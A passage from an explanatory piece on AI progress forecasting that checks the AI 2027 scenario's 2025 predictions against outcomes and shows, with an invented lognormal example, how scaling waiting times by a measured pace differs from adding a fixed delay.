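The individual measures varied even more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when the AI Futures Project compared it with a central run of its original model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the graph it had published, which contained an error.

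Dividing by the pace is ratio scaling applied to waiting times, so it moves late dates further than early ones. At a pace of 75%, an event forecast for one year after the start moves four months later, and one forecast for 20 years after the start moves almost seven years later. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within two years and a median waiting time of five, with waiting times distributed lognormally. The table compares dividing by 0.75 with adding a fixed delay that produces the same median.

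| Correction | Median wait (years) | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% | 6% |
| Divide by 0.75 | 6.7 | 4.6% | 13% |
| Add 20 months | 6.7 | about 1 in 13,000 | 9% |

The two corrections give the same median, but the fixed delay almost eliminates the chance of an early arrival, while the division leaves it at about 1 in 20. That difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare for the next two years.

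This correction makes the dates later, whereas a correction based on the benchmark record of the 2022 tournament would make the forecast progress faster. The two don't conflict, because each applies only to the forecaster whose record it is based on, and *AI 2027* described much faster progress than most forecasters expected.

The division also assumes that the pace measured in 2025 will last. The project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. With that slowdown included, its model of AI development puts the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029. Most of the acceleration in the scenario comes later, when AI systems speed up AI research, so predictions for 2025 could not test how strong that effect will be.
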